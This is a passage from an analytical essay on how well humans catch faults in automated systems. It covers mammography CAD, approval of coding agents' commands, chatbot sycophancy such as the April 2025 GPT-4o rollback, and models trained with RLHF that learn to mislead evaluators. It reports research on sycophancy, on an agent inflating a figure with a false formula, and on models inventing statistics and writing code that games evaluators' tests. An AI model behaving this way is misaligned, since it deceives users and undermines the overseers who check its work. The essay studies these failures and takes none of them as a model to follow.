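These differences between laboratory and clinic had expensive consequences for computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to review. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, and early studies made it look very useful.

Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, estimated that computer-aided detection would raise radiologists' sensitivity from 75.4% to 91.4%, a relative increase of 21.2%. They began with 377 women whose mammograms had looked normal or benign to radiologists 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis. After a review, they concluded that radiologists could have found 123 additional cancers at that earlier stage. They calculated sensitivity without the software as 377 out of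 500. From the software's performance on the missed cancers, they estimated that it would have led radiologists to 80 of the 123.

That calculation assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark. The study didn't test this, because it measured only what the software could mark. If radiologists had acted on only a quarter of the correct marks, they would have found 20 more cancers instead of 80, and the gain would have been about 5%.

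*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* tested 19 radiologists with and without the software on 120 cases, including 31 cancers found between two rounds of screening. With the software, they identified the cancers in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. Under signal detection theory, these rates give a d′ of 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. The software's marks seem to have made the radiologists more willing to recall women without making them better at telling cancers from harmless spots.

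Early evidence from practice was mixed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* contrasts two studies. In 2007, Joshua Fenton's team reported that CAD software didn't improve accuracy at the sites that used it. A year later, Gromet's group found that it raised a single radiologist's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls.

The largest comparison came later, from Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They analysed 625,625 examinations that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience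 with the software doesn't explain the result.

Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had worked both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They may have made errors of omission, like the students in Skitka's flight experiment. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report some visible lesions if the software hadn't marked them. But they urge caution about the result for the 107 because it comes from a subgroup. The radiologists may also have used the software more often on difficult mammograms.

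Cancer is much rarer in screening than in the laboratory study, which helps explain why the laboratory results didn't carry over. In the study of 19 radiologists, the software made 340 marks and marked 16 of the 31 cancers, or about 21 marks for each cancer it marked. Lehman and colleagues calculate that in screening, even an optimistic estimate of the software's benefit implies between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for every cancer the radiologist would otherwise have missed. A radiologist who investigated every mark would send many healthy women for tests, so she learns to dismiss nearly all of them, and the mark on a cancer she has missed looks much like the false ones.

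By 2008, radiologists used the software on 74% of the screening mammograms paid for by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues put its cost at more than $400 million a year nationwide.

### Screening AI that did help in practice

Newer AI has done better in actual screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women.

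The study wasn't randomised. The 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, and the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read the images and what the AI had predicted. Before this adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the adjusted difference comes from the adjustment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden, provides stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with the usual reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. After screening with AI, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer that the screening hadn't found, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be chance, but it met the trial's standard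 for showing that AI was not worse. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Several things had changed since CAD, and the two studies don't show which mattered most. The newer AI interrupted radiologists much less often, and they had much better reason to take its alerts seriously than CAD marks. In PRAIM, radiologists first read each image without any marks. If they judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert pointed to the region and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts among 260,739 women. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted turned out to have cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, although a second radiologist might have found some of those cancers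 anyway.

The AI also redirected radiologists' attention rather than only adding to their work. In MASAI, it determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. In PRAIM, it labeled more than half of the images as normal, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those, compared with 30 seconds on images without a label. In German screening, radiologists also discuss as a group any case that one of them finds suspicious, so one radiologist's false alarm doesn't lead directly to a recall.

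Better screening results don't show how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. In PRAIM, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to a group discussion even though the AI had labeled them normal, and 20 of the women examined had cancer. Calculating a catch rate would also require the number of cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The short reading times suggest that there may have been some.

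The setting can affect the software as well as the people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, where it found more cancers than the first radiologist to read them. When the researchers ran it at 12 live sites without letting it influence care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones. Testers who learn how a system fails on old data may therefore expect different mistakes from the ones it makes in live use.

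### Two measurements of people approving an agent's commands

Mammography studies compare the same professionals in different settings. A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's computer, and for the people who approve its commands, the best available comparison is between two measurements that gave very different results.

The first is a free browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands for 60 seconds. In scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue*, the game's creator asks players how well they can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 40,000 plays with 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

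Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that went outside the agent's task, such as one that reads stored passwords. They most often missed a routine-looking command to run the project's own "analyze" script, which got past them 64.7% of the time. The script sent data to an outside server, and its text was visible just above the command. Players who missed it either hadn't read the text or hadn't understood it.

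Many players who caught every threat did so by blocking a lot of commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time. At the other extreme, 7% approved every command.

The second measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

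The most comparable commands make the gap wider still. Players in the game caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while the testers caught 13.6% of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. But the two measurements differ in nearly every respect:

| | Browser game | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Volunteers who chose to play | 1,053 paid testers |
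| Task | Spot dangerous commands | Do coding work |
| Knowledge of the test | Knew what the game measured | Knew of an evaluation but not its subject |
| Share of dangerous commands | About 34% | One command per session |
| Kind of danger | 37 threats, from obvious to ambiguous | Clearly dangerous commands |
| Competing work | None | The coding task |
| Length | 60 seconds | More than 50 requests in some sessions |
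| Time pressure | A countdown | The pace of the work |
| Cost of an error | Lost points and a short freeze | No harm, since nothing dangerous ran |
| Catch rate | About 66% | 13.6% |

Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. People who choose to play a security game may know more about security than the average tester. The testers had a coding task to finish, and each approval got them closer to finishing it. They also had no reason to expect a dangerous command, while a player who had just seen three would expect a fourth. Because the groups differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell from the two numbers how much each difference contributed. To isolate the effect of instructions, for example, Anthropic would have to repeat its study and tell a random half of the testers to watch for dangerous commands.

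A change of threshold alone could explain a large part of the gap. Suppose that players wrongly blocked 30% of safe commands, which would give them a d′ of about 0.9. In everyday use, people reject only 3% of the agent's requests. If the players raised their threshold until they blocked just 3% of safe commands, they would catch about 17% of the dangerous ones, even if their knowledge and attention stayed the same. If they had wrongly blocked only 20% of safe commands in the game, they would catch 27% of the dangerous ones at the higher threshold. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused safe commands, so there is no way to check this explanation.

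Some misses may depend more on the request than on the person. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They point out that a request to build a project can look harmless while hidden code in the project reads the user's private keys, which even a careful reading of the request won't reveal. A test that uses only visibly dangerous commands can therefore overstate how well people do. The easily checked errors in EduPanel may have had the same effect.

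### Fatigue within a session

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Only testers whose sessions ran past 50 requests could see the command that late. If their sessions were longer because they had harder tasks or approved things faster, fatigue isn't the only cause of the decline.

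In the game, players improved over the first few commands and then got worse towards the end. scalex.dev suggests that they may have been rushing to fit in more commands before time ran out. Fatigue seems a less likely explanation because the game lasted only sixty seconds.

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by radiologists in Norwegian screening by their position in a batch. Correct alarms and false alarms both became less common later in the batch. This suggests that the radiologists had become more reluctant to raise an alarm, since we would expect more false alarms if they had only become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

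A short test can miss such a change. If Anthropic had ended every session after 20 requests, it might have reported a catch rate of around 17%, more than three times the rate for people further into their work. A study of single sessions also can't show how habits develop over hundreds of sessions.

### Approval figures from everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. The rate would be high even if everyone read carefully, because nearly all of the commands are safe, but Anthropic takes it as a sign that many people click without reading.

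Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, which suggests that the same people look critically at some of what it shows them. A plan comes up less often than a permission request, describes the work in words, and arrives when the user has to make a decision anyway. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems either.

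Some users see few permission requests or none. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over all sessions and users caught 13.6% of those they saw, the overall catch rate would be about 10%. Neither the testers nor the game's players could lower their catch rate by skipping permission checks.

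Anthropic had an interest in these results. It designed the comparison and sells the product that did better, auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approval requests. It published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many customers. The automated check blocked 89% of the commands used in the study. Anthropic also says that some customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and that serious unintended harm occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions its safety system had flagged, against 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

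The 13.6% figure still holds for the conditions that Anthropic chose, and with 1,053 testers its margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post, where it reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and warned that the check was no drop-in replacement for careful human review of important systems. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. That advice is consistent with its results if the setting matters a great deal, because a person examining one important change is more like a player of the game than a tester on the fiftieth request.

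Outside commenters have been favorable but cautious. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people out and that the automated check is the better option. He points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it stopped attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The creator of the game also welcomes the change, but scalex.dev recommends limiting what an agent can reach in the first place.

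### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000

To see what these rates would mean in practice, suppose an agent asks permission to run 10,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous.

| Catch rate | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (browser game) | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | 0.5 | 9.5 |

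A developer who relied on the game would expect three or four of every ten dangerous commands to get through, but the study suggests eight or nine would. Fatigue accounts for little of that gap. Even if every user stayed as alert as the testers were early in their sessions, about eight of the ten would still get through. Shorter sessions or more frequent breaks would therefore help much less than one might expect from the drop from 17% to 5%.

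Raising the catch rate to the level in the game could also mean blocking many more safe commands. If users reject 3% of safe commands, they already block about 300 of them for every one or two dangerous ones. If they blocked 30%, as in the calculation above, they would block about 3,000 safe commands to catch six or seven dangerous ones, and few people would keep using an agent if they had to block that many.

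## Sycophancy: when users like the fault

Someone who unknowingly approves a command that deletes their files would have wanted to stop it. A sycophantic AI system, however, tells people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them, so the user who is supposed to object is pleased instead. If you ask a chatbot whether you were right to skip a friend's wedding and it says yes, you may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

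Users' ratings can therefore be worse than uninformative. d′ is near zero when users overlook an error, but it is negative when they like the fault, because they then object to faulty answers less often than to sound ones. For example, if users gave a thumbs-down to 10% of flattering answers and 20% of frank ones, d′ would be −0.44. Collecting more ratings would make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

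### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

This seems to have happened to OpenAI with an update to GPT-4o, the default model for many ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

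Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Internal experts also talked to the model, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no evaluation before the launch tracked it and the testers didn't explicitly flag it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Their impressions were the company's only grounds for holding back the update, and it launched because users had responded well.

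The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

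Willison (2025), in a comment also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The testers had sensed a problem that didn't show in users' average ratings. But they hadn't identified it, and a vague complaint about tone gives a company little reason to suspect that its model will endorse bad decisions. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. Without that false alarm rate, we can't tell how much weight their unease deserved.

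Testers may also see less sycophancy than users do, because the model's answer depends on what the person reveals. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini give feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user. When the user said they really liked the piece, the feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A tester who pastes in a poem without seeming to care about it wouldn't see this. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, and a tester with a new account has no history for it to draw on. This makes the upper-bound argument doubtful for sycophancy.

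The public helped expose the problem, although the users in the A/B tests had approved of the model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, mention a public backlash against the update. The two reactions are compatible because a few users who see the problem have little effect on a test's totals. If 2% of 10,000 users see what is wrong, their ratings add at most 200 thumbs-down to thousands of approvals. After the launch, the same 2% can post their conversations and explain the problem. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests hadn't had the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It doesn't say which evidence convinced it, and the update had reached all its users by the time it was convinced.

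OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Later models

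These promises didn't end sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy by this measure has risen slightly since 2024, but the trend could be due to chance. The measure counts arguments, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's new checks would stop another release like the one in April 2025.

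Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on three sets of questions. Without special instructions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They also had a simulated user repeatedly push for a wrong answer to factual questions. The model ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% when they instructed it to put accuracy before agreement.

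Users kept complaining too. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. One user with anxiety wrote that GPT-5 agreed with everything and supplied illness statistics that made the anxiety worse. Because the researchers searched for words related to flattery, their data can't show what share of users notice sycophancy. Users may also misremember it. One recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and versions after May as sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

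### How users rate sycophantic answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the 2025 study, reports the best-known experiments. There were three, with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute described on a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

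Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality (9% in the live chats) and rated their own willingness to return to the chatbot 13% higher. These percentages compare average scores on a seven-point scale, so the 13% doesn't mean that 13% more people would return. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

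Readers rated the faulty, sycophantic replies modestly higher in quality than the frank ones. In the first experiment with written disputes, the reported averages and margins of error imply that a random reader's rating of the sycophantic reply was higher than another random reader's rating of the frank one about 60% of the time. The EduPanel experts, by contrast, rated outputs with a planted error below sound ones about 77% of the time. Pooling opinions makes the problem worse, because if each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring the flattering answer, a majority of 101 raters will prefer it about 98% of the time.

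The live chats are weaker evidence that people prefer a faulty answer to a sound one, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever had happened. Participants may have disliked unfair criticism as much as they enjoyed unearned praise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, therefore included a neutral chatbot. In their study, 500 people talked briefly about a personal situation with three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance.

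Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, one that put accuracy first, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the other three on respect and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower on satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. Yet the accuracy-first version had resisted pressure from a simulated user best, while the strongly sycophantic one kept to the right answer on only 8.7% of questions.

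The participants were discussing opinions and never saw those factual questions, so they didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. The study also can't show whether they disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it. In a second study, 198 people each revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions.

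Users don't always like a chatbot more when it agrees with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on a five-point scale.

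| Study | Versions compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Siding with the user, or against | Siding with the user |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Sycophantic (54.6%) |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first, ordinary, two sycophantic | Any of the others over accuracy-first |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Ordinary, by a very small margin |

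The results are consistent with each other if users' approval rises with a model's agreement up to about the level of today's ordinary models, then levels off or falls slightly. In that case, a developer who relied on ratings would see them fall when a model was made franker, but might see no change when it became more sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that sycophantic advice can be useful. The ordinary chatbot favored people's initial leanings, but people with opposite leanings made more similar choices when they talked to it than when they decided alone. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer, apparently because it supplied enough information to outweigh its bias. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. These researchers were forecasting users' decisions rather than catching faults, but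 OpenAI's biology specialists made a similar kind of forecast when they judged how much a model would help a novice.

### Whether users notice

People who like a sycophantic answer may not realise that it is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot confirmed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the sycophantic one but rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. When an interviewer asked what differences they had noticed, 12 students named none, five mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting, and seven described something like sycophancy. With so few students, the true share who miss it could be from about half to 85%.

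Several students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions. But the students rated the other chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, so a specific question revealed a difference that a general question about helpfulness did not.

Sycophancy is hard to notice partly because every statement in a sycophantic answer can be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (*A Rational Analysis*, 2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind a set of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Suppose someone guesses that they are multiples of four, and a chatbot offers 8, 12 and 16 as examples. All three are even, so there is no error to catch, but they make the wrong guess look right. Of the people who saw random even numbers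 instead, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot.

Users may notice the signs of sycophancy that matter least. Noshin and colleagues found that people on Reddit recognised it by words such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of an answer. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on decisions better than flattery did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports experiments with 3,285 people, attributes the effect on political attitudes to one-sided facts and the effect on enjoyment to validation. A developer could therefore remove the gushing praise, and with it many of the complaints, but leave the more influential one-sided content.

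Some Reddit users had better methods, such as comparing answers from several chatbots or pretending to be someone else. One who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether it would object, which amounts to seeding errors. ChatGPT approved them all. This method works only for people who can think of an idea they know is bad.

When researchers ask directly, ordinary users can tell how supportive a chatbot is. In a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, and their ratings distinguished the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions as intended. But users can recognise support without recognising that it is undeserved. In the political experiments, people considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues,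 participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

Warning people about a chatbot's sycophancy changes their opinion of the chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's effect on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and considered it less objective than people who saw no banner did, but the banner didn't reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to make amends. The study can't rule out a small benefit, because the margin of error for how right people felt includes a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers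 had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. They didn't ask anyone to look for sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people find it when they try.

Experts who know what to look for can identify sycophancy consistently. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians independently read 95 simulated emergency consultations and judged whether the AI had given in to the patient. One said it had in 45.3% of them and the other in 44.2%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.936, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel of AI judges agreed with the physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other. The physicians' task was narrower than judging open-ended conversations with GPT-4o, but the result suggests that OpenAI's testers may have lacked a definition of sycophancy more than the ability to recognize it.

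It is harder to establish whether experts do better than lay people. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares how lay people and clinically trained raters judge the same chatbot replies to people seeking emotional support, using two experts' judgments as the standard. This design measures how closely lay people match experts, but it can't show that experts catch more, because it treats them as correct by definition. Lay raters who read someone else's conversation also have an advantage over users, since the chatbot isn't flattering them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is, was developed with such raters.

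### Noticing it and wanting it anyway

Other users know that a chatbot is flattering them and want it to continue. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for emotional support. In the experiment with three assistants, people who chose the sycophantic one were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Such a preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may get what they need from an uncritical answer, though the same answer could do harm if they were deciding whether to leave their job.

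Ratings don't distinguish people who miss the flattery from people who enjoy it. Suppose 100 users receive a sycophantic answer that is bad for them. Seventy don't notice the flattery, 20 notice and like it, and 10 notice and object, so the catch rate is 10%. If a better interface made all 100 notice but two thirds still liked the answer, the catch rate would rise to only about 33%. Helping people notice couldn't raise it further, because the other 67 would already have noticed.

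A developer can deal with the first problem by asking users more specific questions, such as whether the chatbot offered alternatives or mentioned the other person's point of view. The second problem needs a measure that doesn't depend on approval. In the written disputes, Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in the conflict. Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher than the frank ones, but 75% of those who had read a frank reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

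Naveed and Fain used a test that needs no user ratings. They described 1,591 conflicts to the model twice, once from each side, and counted how often it told both people they weren't at fault. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7% of cases, the ordinary version in 24.6% and the accuracy-first version in 19.4%. Some of these verdicts may be right, since a conflict can arise without anyone being to blame. But neither person could discover the contradiction from their own conversation, while a tester who saw both answers would notice it.

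## Deception: catching outputs that mislead

Users may accept a sycophantic answer because they like it. Other faulty answers get through because they look right, and how well people catch these depends partly on how the fault arose. An honest error is an undisguised mistake. A polished error comes from a model whose training rewarded it for looking right, so even its mistakes look right. A deceptive output serves to create a false belief, either because someone told the model to mislead or because misleading people helps the model pursue a goal.

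*LH-Deception* (2025), a study of AI agents in long simulated tasks, gives examples from a single run. In one round, the agent made a minor, honest arithmetic error. In another, it reported a critical number that was ten times too high and justified it with a false formula. Someone who saw only the results could not have told the honest error from the deceptive one, and someone who looked for the reasoning behind the inflated number would have found apparent support for it. A human expert took three hours to review the run's 16 rounds, or about 11 minutes per round, which few users would spend on a chatbot's answer.

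### Why the usual cues fail

People who can't easily check a claim tend to judge it by how it's presented. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted answers that were wrong but well written. People judge whether other people are lying in a similar way. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combines results from many experiments, people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A fluent, detailed and confident answer seems competent.

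Such cues can help reviewers catch honest errors, which often come with muddled explanations. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of wrong answers with a muddled explanation and 20% of those with a clear one. If three quarters of a model's wrong answers have muddled explanations, reviewers catch half of all its errors. If training then makes every explanation clear without correcting the answers, the catch rate falls to 20%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Deceptive outputs can lower the catch rate in the same way, since anyone trying to mislead has a reason to avoid sounding confused.

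### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a model on raters' preferences, produces convincing errors. In RLHF, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and then scores the first model's outputs during training.

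For a reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

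For a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write tests and run the program. Both groups practised first and earned more for correct judgments. In each task, they judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which outputs were which.

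The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One imitated evaluations of similar answers, and the other imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs (100% minus the catch rate) and how often they were mistaken overall.

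| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the models' training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the models were barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Assuming about half of the model's answers were right, they rejected roughly 52% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones, so their d′ was below zero. It is also below zero when users prefer flattery to a frank answer.

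Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models' errors were harder to spot. In the reading task, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its made-up statistics. In the programming task, the trained model's programs were tangled and hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their three to five tests, and wrong programs could pass them all. In one example, the trained model's program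 passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

### Doubts about the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), they argue that the training was less ordinary than it seemed. During training on the reading task, the model received only the start of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

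When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems to depend on the details of the training. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

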